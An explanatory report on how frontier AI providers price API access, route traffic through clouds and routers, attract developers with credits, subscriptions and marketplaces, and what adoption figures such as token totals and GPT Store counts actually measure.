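# Developer ecosystems around frontier model APIs: how providers attract builders and what adoption data can show

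## How a model reaches the people who build with it

A few companies train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. The best-known providers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has its own assistant (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respectively) and also sells access to the underlying models to developers, the people and firms that build software on them. A developer's program sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. The chat window on a shop's website and the summary button in an email program may run on the same model, and their users may not know which company provides it.

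Providers compete for developers through price cuts, free credits and other means, and they publish figures on how many developers they have won and how much those developers use the models. Journalists, officials and investors cite these figures as evidence of how far AI has spread or which company is ahead. What each figure covers depends on the point between the model and the finished product where the count was taken.

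### One request and its price

An API call is a request from a program together with the model's reply. The program names a model, attaches a secret key that identifies the paying account, and sends some text. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the program sends a question about the capital of France and the model replies with a sentence naming Paris.

Providers measure text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and set prices per million tokens. Input tokens are everything the program sends. Output tokens are everything the model generates, which for many current models includes reasoning tokens produced before the answer. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but does not show developers the raw reasoning. Its guide gives an example of the usage record returned with each reply, with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning.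 At most 162 of the 1,261 tokens were part of the visible answer.

In late November 2026 OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6.1 Sol, the second most expensive of its four flagship models, was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price the example call costs about 1.2 cents, of which about one cent is for reasoning. Reasoning's share of the output varies widely. In a test by the consultancy Classmethod, described in *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock*, a 16-token question produced 1,010 output tokens, only 145 of them reasoning. Developers can turn reasoning up or down with a setting called effort, and a hard problem can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches the developer's token limit while it is still reasoning, the developer pays and gets no answer.

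Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and can reuse when a new request begins with the same text. GPT-6.1 Sol's cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary price, although putting text into the cache costs somewhat more than ordinary input.

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a customer-support assistant. Every request opens with the same 4,000 tokens of instructions and returns policy. The customer's message adds 200, and the model produces 500 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. Each request costs about 1.6 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol without caching and about 0.9 cents once the opening text is cached. Of the 5,000 tokens counted, the customer wrote 200 and read 300.

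Even the input count varies by provider. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input total, while Anthropic reports them in a separate field, according to documentation from Doubleword, an AI infrastructure company. The retailer's question is therefore 4,200 input tokens by OpenAI's count and 200 by Anthropic's.

A support question usually takes more than one API call. If a customer asks where their sofa is, the model needs the retailer's order records, so it replies with a request to run a function that the retailer has defined. The retailer's program looks up the order and sends the result back in a second call, along with the conversation so far, and the model uses these to write its answer. The provider therefore logs two calls for one customer question.

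Building that connection again for every model and tool is tedious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard begun by Anthropic, gives these connections a common form. The retailer puts a small program, an MCP server, in front of its order records. Any application that supports the standard can get a list of the server's functions, pass it to a model, and forward the model's requests to the server. The model can come from any provider, so the number of MCP servers does not measure use of any one provider's models.

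### The routes, and who sees the traffic

In the simplest arrangement, the retailer opens an account with a provider such as OpenAI. The retailer's program calls OpenAI's API, and OpenAI runs the model and bills the retailer. OpenAI can see the token counts and, within limits, the text. Since March 2023 it has not trained on API data by default, but its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. Some customers arrange for it to retain nothing. OpenAI's records would be the best evidence of what people do with a model, but outsiders do not have them.

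Many firms already rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft, and would rather add a model to that bill than open another account. All three resell other companies' models. AWS does so through Amazon Bedrock, which has carried OpenAI's frontier models since 28 April, when AWS announced them in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). According to AWS's *Data protection*, the model's maker delivers the model and AWS copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team controls. The maker has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. If the retailer moves its assistant to Bedrock, it pays AWS the same price that OpenAI charges directly, and OpenAI can no longer see the conversations. OpenAI presumably still receives some total when the two companies settle accounts, but a total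 does not show what anyone used the model for.

These rules can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for thirty days' retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). No earlier model on Bedrock had that condition. By November, AWS's *Data retention* listed the setting as legacy. AWS now keeps Fable traffic for up to thirty days and may review it, but Anthropic receives none of the content.

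The company that bills a customer may not be the one that runs the model. AWS (2026) launched a second way to buy Claude in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates this service, unlike the first, and processes the prompts, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes a similar pair of options from Google. On Microsoft's cloud, who runs the model depends on who made it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make prompts available to OpenAI, though Microsoft staff may read flagged samples. Claude is in the same catalogue and on the same Azure bill, but Anthropic operates it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

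| What the retailer buys | Who runs the model | Who bills | Do prompts reach the model's maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Not under the default or zero-retention settings |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Yes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Google governs the data for the rest |
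| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Claude on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic | Microsoft | Yes |

Fable 5 is unusual in that its data-sharing terms depend on the cloud provider. Customers who use it through Bedrock share nothing with Anthropic, but Google Cloud customers must agree to share their prompts and responses before they can use it.

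Developers have practical reasons to pick one row over another. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data. It typically offers new features on the platform it runs itself on the day they come out. OpenAI's own API can connect directly to a remote MCP server, but OpenAI's models on Bedrock cannot, so the retailer's program would have to make the connection itself. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists the same limitation.

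A router is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models through one API, which makes it easy to switch between them. The best-known is OpenRouter, which offered more than 300 models from over 60 suppliers in 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If the retailer uses a router, two companies handle each question. OpenRouter records the token counts and timing of every request and sorts a small sample of prompts by topic. It keeps the text only if the customer opts in, except for suspected child abuse material and certain models whose terms require keeping text for safety reasons. The company that runs the model also receives the prompt and handles it under its own retention policy, but it may not be able to tell that the request came from a furniture shop.

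With coding agents, the traffic comes from building the product rather than from customers using it. In a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a model writes and runs code over many steps, and developers often pay for it by monthly subscription. If the retailer's engineers used Codex to write the support assistant, OpenAI would receive the retailer's code but not its customers' questions, and the finished assistant could run on a competitor's model. Developers can also use these agents through a cloud provider. AWS lets firms run Codex through Bedrock and pay by the token, with no subscription per engineer, and Claude Code works with Claude on Microsoft's cloud. When an engineer switches from a subscription to cloud billing, the provider's subscriber count falls and cloud spending rises, even though the engineer still uses the same tool.

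The retailer could also skip the website and offer its service inside another company's assistant. OpenAI, for instance, offers plugins that extend ChatGPT and Codex. A customer asks ChatGPT about the sofa, and ChatGPT contacts the retailer's order system when needed. The retailer makes no API call and buys no tokens. OpenAI has the whole conversation, while the retailer sees only what reaches its own system, perhaps an order number.

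All of these routes leave a record with some outside company, but open-weight models need not, because their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are prominent families, and OpenAI has released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. If the retailer runs one on its own servers, nobody outside sees the traffic, and the maker has no way of knowing that the assistant exists. Still, plenty of open-weight use passes through other companies. AWS's *OpenAI models* covers gpt-oss alongside the closed GPT-6.1 Sol, and AWS runs both. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, a figure that covers one router's traffic and excludes models on private machines.

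### Missing use and double counting

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month at 5,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. Its engineers send 20 million tokens directly to OpenAI, 10 million to OpenAI through OpenRouter, 15 million to an OpenAI model on Bedrock, and 5 million to an open-weight model on the retailer's own server.

OpenAI's API logs then show 30 million tokens, OpenRouter's 10 million and AWS's 15 million. Each number is correct, but none is the retailer's total. Adding them gives 55 million, which counts the OpenRouter traffic twice and leaves out the private server. The retailer would also appear as a customer in all three companies' records, so adding up their customers would count one developer three times.

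The same tokens can be counted twice even when no router is involved. When a retailer uses Claude on Microsoft's cloud, the tokens appear on an Azure invoice, and Anthropic also stores usage and billing data for those calls. Microsoft could include the tokens in a figure for its cloud and Anthropic could include them in a figure for Claude, and both figures would be correct. On Bedrock, only AWS has the detailed logs, so the model maker's published total includes those tokens only if the maker adds the usage its resellers report.

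## How providers win developers and keep them

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 with a waiting list for access to GPT-3, its text model at the time, and reviewed each product before release. In March 2021 the company reported more than 300 applications running on GPT-3, a number that depended on its review process as well as on demand. It dropped the waiting list that November. In March 2023 it began selling the model behind ChatGPT at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of the closest earlier model. Anthropic and Google released APIs that year, and a developer with a payment card could soon choose among several providers.

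Since then, providers have had to recruit developers. Their methods cost money, and many also raise adoption figures, because a free token adds as much to a usage total as a paid one.

### Price cuts and cheaper models

An app that handles 10,000 requests a day, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, uses 900 million input tokens and 150 million output tokens in 30 days. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the app's bill for the 30 days would be 900 × $8 plus 150 × $40, or $13,200.

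Few apps need the top model for everything, so providers sell cheaper ones beside it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions in July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* summed them up as good (Luna), better (Terra) and best (Sol). Astra now sits above Sol. The blogger and programmer Willison (2026) recorded GPT-6.1 Terra's price at its release in October as $1 and $5, about ten times that of Luna. The same app costs very different amounts across the range:

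| Model | Input price | Output price | Input cost | Output cost | 30-day bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $7,200 | $6,000 | $13,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1,800 | $1,500 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $900 | $750 | $1,650 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $90 | $75 | $165 |

Reports differ on whether Sol costs a fifth or a quarter as much as Astra, and the answer depends on the date. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at DevDay, its yearly developer conference, and advertised it at one-fifth of Astra's input and output prices. That was correct for GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 for input and $50 for output, compared with $2 and $10 for Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November at $8 and $40, and Sol's prices stayed the same, so Sol now costs a quarter as much. Neither fraction applied to cached input at the time of DevDay,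 when it cost ten times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-6.1 Sol.

In August OpenAI charged a promotional price of $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late September GPT-6 Sol cost half that, which would have cut the app's bill on the Sol tier from $6,600 to $3,300 for the same traffic. Anthropic's prices were similar. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, noted that GPT-6 Astra launched at the same list price as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Bills can still differ at the same list price, because providers divide text into tokens differently and some models reason at greater length than others.

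OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that pricing tokens "doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a finished task. OpenAI already lets some large customers pay only when the AI completes a job, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Under that arrangement, OpenAI earns nothing from the tokens used in a failed attempt.

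Cheap models make token use a weaker guide to revenue, even when customers pay for every token. If the app moved from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI would process the same 1.05 billion tokens a month but collect $165 instead of $13,200. A provider's token total can therefore double because it won new customers or because lower prices made new uses affordable for existing ones. Better models can lower the total. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so the same work would count as less use.

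### Free credits, and free tokens for data

Providers often give startups credits to begin building. In 2025 Google's programme for AI startups offered up to $350,000 in cloud credits, enough to cover a $3,300 monthly bill for almost nine years. Individuals get smaller sums. Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon let you sign in to other apps* described a 2025 offer of $5 in API credits to ChatGPT Plus subscribers who linked their account through Codex's command-line tool, and up to $50 to Pro subscribers. The provider hopes that a developer who builds a first version on its models will stay when the credits run out. Until then, a count of active accounts does not distinguish that developer from paying ones.

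Some providers offer free use in exchange for data. Google lets developers use some Gemini models free, within limits, and its terms for the free service let it use their prompts to improve its products. OpenAI makes the trade more explicit by giving free tokens to eligible organisations that choose to share their API inputs and outputs. According to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, accounts in the higher usage tiers receive up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million a day on a group of smaller ones. Accounts in the two lowest paid tiers get a quarter of those amounts.

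Ten million tokens a day is 300 million a month. At August's list prices and the worked app's ratio of input to output, that many tokens would have cost about $1,030 on GPT-5.6 Terra and about $103 on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gives up that revenue in exchange for real prompts it can use for testing and training. Enterprise customers and accounts with zero data retention cannot share their traffic, so OpenAI gets no prompts this way from many of its largest and most cautious customers.

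The free tokens appear in the organisation's usage total but not in its costs. On its help page, OpenAI recommends comparing the two to check that the offer is working. An outsider who sees only total tokens processed cannot make that comparison.

### Copied formats, documentation and conferences

A developer who has already written a program for one provider's API has a reason not to try another, and rivals remove much of that reason by copying the API's format. The sample code in *GPT-6 Astra Price* (Maren, 2026), a guide from the reseller CometAPI, imports OpenAI's software kit and changes two settings, the secret key and the web address, so that requests go to CometAPI. Google added an OpenAI-compatible endpoint to Gemini in 2024, and Anthropic did the same for Claude the next year. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied Anthropic's format too, so that developers could run Claude Code on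 DeepSeek's models. As a result, a program's use of OpenAI's kit is weak evidence that it uses OpenAI's models, and so are download counts for the kit.

Rivals are best able to copy a provider's older and simpler features. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the model answers ordinary requests through Chat Completions, the older interface that most rivals imitate, but can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API. APIYI, another reseller, lists computer use and a hosted command line as further features found only in the Responses API. APIYI describes the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as a change of model name, whereas developers who leave OpenAI may have to rewrite whatever depends on the newer interface.

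Providers also spend heavily on documentation, sample programs and software development kits, and they now write for coding agents as well as for people. OpenAI publishes a plain-text index of its developer guides for models to read, and it runs an MCP server that lets agents look up the documentation while they write code. If agents write much of the code that calls an API, the model used in the sample code has an advantage. The first example in OpenAI's September announcement of its hosted agents uses GPT-6 Astra, which was then the company's most expensive general model.

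At OpenAI's DevDay, Anthropic's Code with Claude and Google I/O, providers announce new products and bring developers together in person. Press and bloggers attend as guests. Willison disclosed in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (2026) that OpenAI had given him a free ticket and a seat in its "creator" area. On the way there he tried to build a tool for the blog with OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, ran into problems and finished it with Claude Code. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) told developers that they could launch products to 1.2 billion weekly users. That number describes ChatGPT's audience and doesn't show how many people will open any one developer's product.

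Consultants get their own programme because they often choose the supplier for a large firm. Channel Dive reported in June that OpenAI had put $150 million into a partner network and wanted 300,000 consultants trained and certified by the end of the year. By November the trade magazine CRN was reporting 300,000 badges. That figure may count some consultants more than once, and it does not measure how many went on to build anything.

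### Open standards and open code

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, when ChatGPT had many more users than Claude. Shops and software companies had little reason to write connectors that worked only with Claude. They had more reason to write ones that any assistant could use, and connectors written for other companies' products would also work with Claude. OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025, and Google followed within weeks. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic handed MCP to the new body, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files of instructions that software projects provide for coding agents.

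The move to a neutral foundation reassured rivals that Anthropic could not change the rules to suit itself. Anthropic also gave up a possible advantage, since a connector written for Claude now works equally well with Claude's competitors.

OpenAI has opened a different layer, the harness, which is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. It keeps track of the conversation, runs the tools, asks a person for approval and feeds the results back. The code for OpenAI's Codex harness was public by February, when Willison (2026) pointed to it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news portal's itemised account of the later DevDay, lists the open-sourcing among that day's releases. In August, *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) invited developers to build the harness into their own products and named GitHub, JetBrains and Cisco among the companies that had done so. In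 a tax-preparation pilot by two other firms, an agent built on Codex worked on 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by about a third.

OpenAI's open harness gives developers code they can inspect and change, and OpenAI gets products whose agents call its models. Bonamy and Choi say that access to the models, and to the services OpenAI hosts, remains separate from the open code. Developers can configure the harness to call another company's model, but it works with OpenAI's from the start. Anthropic keeps the harness of Claude Code closed, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex* observes, but it sells developers access to much of the same machinery through the Claude Agent SDK. Google released its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, as open source in June 2025 and let anyone with a personal Google account make 1,000 free requests a day.

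### ChatGPT plans in other companies' products

A ChatGPT subscription includes an allowance for Codex. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, which would buy about 6.4 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Sol through the API at the worked app's mix of input and output. A developer who keeps a coding agent busy all day can use far more than that, although much of the traffic is cheap because the input is cached. *This will get you banned from your ChatGPT subscription*, a post on the blog of Manifest, which makes software for routing requests between models, calls such a plan one of the cheapest ways to run a model.

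Other companies' tools began to accept these plans before DevDay. In May the code editor Zed let its users sign in with a ChatGPT account and use OpenAI's models within the allowance they already paid for. Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* explains how that company's agent does this. The user signs in the same way as in Codex, the agent sends its requests to the Codex service, and OpenAI charges them against the plan, with no API key or per-token bill.

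OpenAI made this an official programme at DevDay. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, counted about 15 initial partners, and 凤凰网 counted 16. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, signing in gives the partner the user's name, email address and profile picture. The partner's product can then ask separately for permission to draw on the user's plan, and the user can limit how much it uses. For now OpenAI chooses the partners, and other developers can register their interest through a form.

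If the worked app joined the programme and half of its requests came from people with ChatGPT plans, its bill on GPT-6.2 Sol would fall from $3,300 to $1,650. Each month, 525 million tokens would move from its API account to its users' subscriptions, so the account would show half the use even though the app was as busy as before. OpenAI's count of Codex users could also rise, depending on how it counts them, because someone who uses only Docker's agent still sends requests to the Codex service.

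The subsidy is hard to sustain, and providers have adjusted it in different directions. According to Zed, Anthropic announced in May that plan subscribers who use its Agent SDK would draw on separately billed credits from 15 June, and Manifest reports that Anthropic later limited its subscriptions to its own apps. OpenAI has stayed more relaxed, though Manifest asks in another post whether it would keep paying if outside tools hypothetically grew from a tenth of Codex traffic to half. OpenAI already shows signs of tightening. 凤凰网 complained in the headline of *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) that OpenAI had halved the allowances at DevDay. A new $500 plan gives 25 times as much use as Plus for 25 times the price, so heavy users who upgrade get no volume discount. When a provider cuts an allowance, token use can drop or move to the API while the number of subscribers stays the same.

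### Spending tiers and commitments

Providers limit how many requests and tokens an account can send per minute, and they raise the limit as the account spends more. In 2025 OpenAI placed a customer in its first paid tier after $5 of payments and in the fifth and highest after $1,000. Anthropic had four tiers, and the highest began at $400. The limits protect providers from fraud and sudden surges. They also encourage developers to stay with one provider, because a developer who splits spending between two moves up more slowly at both, and one who switches may start again near the bottom. The number of free tokens OpenAI gives developers in exchange for their data also depends on their tier. Because the thresholds are low, a count of top-tier customers would include some quite small businesses.

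Large customers usually sign a contract committing them to spend a certain sum over a period in exchange for a discount. Governments negotiate similar terms. Constantin (2026) reported on 4 December, in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, that the state's agencies can now use ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and at half the usual price for usage. Anthropic had made a comparable deal for Claude some months earlier. Because there is no fee per user to discourage agencies from opening accounts, the number of state employees with access is a poor measure of how many use the service.

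At DevDay, OpenAI gave customers another reason to sign a larger commitment. Its new Marketplace lets eligible enterprise customers spend part of what they have already committed on other companies' software. 凤凰网 counted 32 sellers at launch. One of them, DevRev (2026), which makes customer-support software, announced that OpenAI's customers could apply their commitment to its products. The large cloud providers' marketplaces work the same way. If a firm commits $1 million to OpenAI and spends $200,000 of it on DevRev, the contract is still worth $1 million, but at most $800,000 pays for OpenAI's own products. DevRev's software may call OpenAI's models, in which case some of the $200,000 comes back to OpenAI as API use. According to OpenAI's job advertisement, the person hired to run the marketplace will be responsible for adoption and transaction volume, so figures on these may well appear.

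OpenAI also sells through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Since 9 November, customers have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS and count eligible spending towards their AWS spending commitments, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, that the cloud providers have "committed customers with large budgets". A firm that has committed more to AWS than it needs can spend the remainder on ChatGPT. Such a purchase may be weaker evidence of demand than one made with new money, because the firm had already committed to spending the budget.

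### Stored conversations and hosted agents

With Anthropic's main API, a developer's program stores the conversation and resends it with every call, because the model has no memory between calls. OpenAI's Responses API can store the conversation instead, so the program sends only the new message and the previous reply's identifier. OpenAI then adds the earlier text and bills it as input again.

Long conversations produce large token counts because the input to each call includes all the earlier questions and answers. Suppose a customer asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and receives ten answers of 300. The first call has 100 input tokens, the second has 500 and the tenth has 3,700. Over the whole conversation the provider counts 19,000 input tokens, of which the customer wrote 1,000. Caching makes most of the repeated text cheap.

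Storage is convenient, but it makes leaving a provider harder because a developer can copy the visible messages to a rival but not the hidden reasoning. Results from Bonamy and Choi suggest how much that reasoning can help. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept earlier reasoning and compressed the history as it grew, and output tokens fell sixfold. This is OpenAI's own result on one test that rewards a long memory, and it combines two changes, so the effect is probably smaller for most apps.

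OpenAI is retiring fine-tuning, which made it harder for customers to switch providers. Fine-tuning trains a private version of a model on a customer's own examples, and the customer cannot move that version to another provider. The service is closed to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who depend on them will then have to rebuild on another model, from OpenAI or a competitor.

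Hosted agents go further than stored conversations because the provider runs the whole agent. OpenAI opened such a service to all developers on 10 September (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). In one call, the developer specifies the task, the model, the tools and the computer the agent will work on. OpenAI runs the Codex harness and keeps the agent going, for days if necessary. The computer can belong to OpenAI, the developer or one of nine partners, including Cloudflare and Oracle. At DevDay, OpenAI gave the agents the ability to operate a computer's screen and, with AWS, announced a version that runs on Bedrock. Anthropic opened a similar service, Claude Managed Agents, in April 2026, and Google has offered one on its cloud since 2025.

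OpenAI charges nothing extra for running the harness and earns its money on tokens and tools. In the announcement's example, a request to investigate errors on a web service lets the agent start up to three subagents. These are further instances of the model that work at the same time, each with its own copy of the context it needs, so one request can produce as much traffic as several ordinary ones. Ciridae, a customer quoted in the announcement, raised its score on an internal test from 0.71 to 0.85 with the service and cut delays to a quarter of what they had been. Because the harness is open source, a company in Ciridae's position could leave and run it on its own machines, but it would have to move its stored sessions, files and passwords and keep the agents running itself.

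## App stores inside AI assistants

A developer who calls an API still has to find customers. Since 2023, OpenAI has tried four formats for letting outside developers reach ChatGPT's existing users. For each format, it has had to decide who may publish, what to check before publication, how users find what is published, who pays the developer and who deals with users afterwards. These decisions have changed, so listing counts from different formats don't measure the same thing.

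OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A company such as Expedia or Instacart published a machine-readable description of its API, and ChatGPT called that API when a user's question needed it. Only paying subscribers could use plugins, and they could switch on at most three at a time. In November 2023 OpenAI announced custom GPTs, which subscribers could set up by typing instructions and uploading files. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, and OpenAI discontinued plugins that April, according to a Coursera guide.

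Apps in ChatGPT followed in October 2025. An app can show its own interface inside the conversation. For example, someone looking for a house sees Zillow's map and filters. The plugins of 2026 have little in common with those of 2023 except the name. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can bundle skills (reusable instructions for a task), connected apps, and extensions, which let users open an app full screen from the sidebar or edit files with it.

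| Format | Who could publish | How users found it | What the builder could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin (2023) | Developers with an API, after review | Small store inside ChatGPT | Nothing from OpenAI |
| Custom GPT (2023–26) | Subscribers, no coding needed | Leaderboard, search, direct links | A promised share based on use |
| App (2025) | Chosen partners, then any developer after review | Directory, or inside a conversation | Sales on the builder's own site |
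| Plugin (2026) | Developers, after review; workspaces can also publish internally | Directory, suggestions, automatic use once installed | No payments in OpenAI's user guide |

### Who may publish

The GPT Store had the easiest listing requirements. To list a GPT, a builder had to share it with everyone and verify a name or website, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. OpenAI then reviewed it using automated checks and human reviewers, but some GPTs that broke the rules or were insecure still got through. Public GPTs that called outside APIs, through connections known as actions, also needed a link to a privacy policy. If OpenAI blocked a listing, the builder could sometimes appeal but could not edit the GPT while the appeal was open, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*.

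OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT with seven partner companies, including Booking.com, Canva and Spotify, according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*. Other developers could build and test apps but could not submit them until 17 December, when OpenAI published *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025), apps had to suit all audiences and respect the terms of any outside service whose content they used, and the first approved apps would appear in the new year.

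凤凰网 reported that OpenAI revised the submission process again at DevDay 2026. OpenAI now reviews plugins from selected developers for quality, reliability and usefulness, and gives those that pass an "OpenAI Verified" badge in the public directory. It warns customers that the badge does not replace their own security review. In November a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the company had rejected a plugin in its ordinary review for accepting the names of medicines and medical conditions, although the directory listed similar biomedical plugins. One complaint can't establish how consistent the ordinary review is, but the size of the directory depends on how strict that review is.

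Employers can also control which apps their staff use. Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace can allow all outside GPTs, only approved ones or none, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. They can also have a plugin installed automatically for every eligible member, so a company with 10,000 eligible staff could add 10,000 installations without any employee having asked for the plugin.

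### How users find an app

The GPT Store worked much like the app store on a phone. OpenAI picked some GPTs to feature, and a leaderboard showed popular and trending ones by category. The store had no complete list, so users had to find other GPTs by searching for keywords or following links from elsewhere.

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* that the store had about 17,000 GPTs under its seven named categories on 28 March 2024. The group, based at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, found the categories confusing. None covered finance, travel or health, and one was named after DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which would mean little to a newcomer who wanted a logo. Independent sites such as GPTs Hunter compiled much longer lists by crawling the store and accepting links from users.

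Users can find apps and plugins in ChatGPT's directory, which in 2026 has sections for popular and new plugins, and ChatGPT can also suggest them during a conversation. OpenAI told developers in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* that apps meeting its basic standards could be listed, and that better-designed ones might appear more prominently both in the directory and in conversations. Shipper picked out in-chat recommendations as one of the main things DevDay offered developers.

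Once a user has installed a plugin, ChatGPT uses it whenever it seems relevant, even if the user does not name it. Suppose a customer installs the furniture retailer's plugin to track a sofa. Months later, the customer asks ChatGPT for help moving house, and ChatGPT calls the plugin again to check the sofa's dimensions. The retailer's server logs a second use, but the log may not show whether the customer or ChatGPT chose to use the plugin.

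Neither Anthropic nor Google has built a single store like the GPT Store. In July 2025, Anthropic opened a directory of connectors containing MCP servers it had reviewed, and users can also add an unlisted server by entering its address. In Claude Code, anyone can publish a catalogue of plugins as a code repository without Anthropic's approval. Google's nearest equivalent to the custom GPT is the Gem, a version of Gemini with saved instructions and files, which users share much as they share documents. In October 2025, Google opened a gallery of extensions for its command-line agent and ranked them by GitHub stars. Programmers use stars as bookmarks and may never have installed the extensions they star.

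### Who keeps the user

The builder of a custom GPT learns very little about the people who use it. OpenAI runs the model under the user's ChatGPT plan, so the builder doesn't pay for tokens. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot view individual conversations. They can see how many conversations a GPT has had and how users rate it. If the GPT uses an action to call an outside service, that service receives the relevant part of the user's request. A user's employer can see more than the builder, because OpenAI gives large customers access to staff conversations with GPTs through its compliance tools.

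Apps and plugins suit companies that already have customers. Someone who connects a Spotify or Coinbase account signs in to that service, so the company can identify them. If a trade made through the Coinbase plugin goes wrong, the user has to contact Coinbase, because OpenAI's support staff cannot see or reverse it. OpenAI does keep the conversation that led to the trade. A teacher whose plugin contains only instructions for marking essays has no service for users to sign in to, so the teacher cannot identify them this way.

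### From three million GPTs to the ones people used

When the store opened, OpenAI announced that users had created more than 3 million GPTs in two months. It said "many" builders had shared theirs but gave no number. The total therefore included private GPTs, abandoned experiments and GPTs that subscribers had set up for brief use.

Outsiders could count only public GPTs. In March 2024 the largest independent list, GPTs App, had 798,000 entries, about a quarter of OpenAI's total. Su and colleagues thought private GPTs might explain the gap. Another independent list, GPTs Hunter, advertised 507,000 GPTs on its homepage but had only 323,000 in its categories.

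The group then built its own dataset for the 2025 version of *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*. In January 2025, the researchers used five computers to collect links from three independent sites and request each GPT's details from OpenAI's store. They then searched the store for the names of the GPTs they had found, collected any others that appeared, and repeated the process. After removing duplicates and dead links, they had 722,349 working GPTs by 292,403 builders.

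About 90% of these GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations, and fewer than 0.1% had more than 100,000. Depending on the category, 48% to 65% had fewer than ten, a number a builder might reach through testing alone.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs created, public or private | Over 3 million | January 2024 | OpenAI |
| Entries on the largest independent list | 798,000 | March 2024 | Su and colleagues |
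| Public GPTs found and working | 722,349 | January 2025 | Su and colleagues |
| Of those, GPTs with 100 or more conversations | About 72,000 | January 2025 | Calculated from the same study |
| Of those, GPTs with over 100,000 conversations | Fewer than about 720 | January 2025 | Calculated from the same study |

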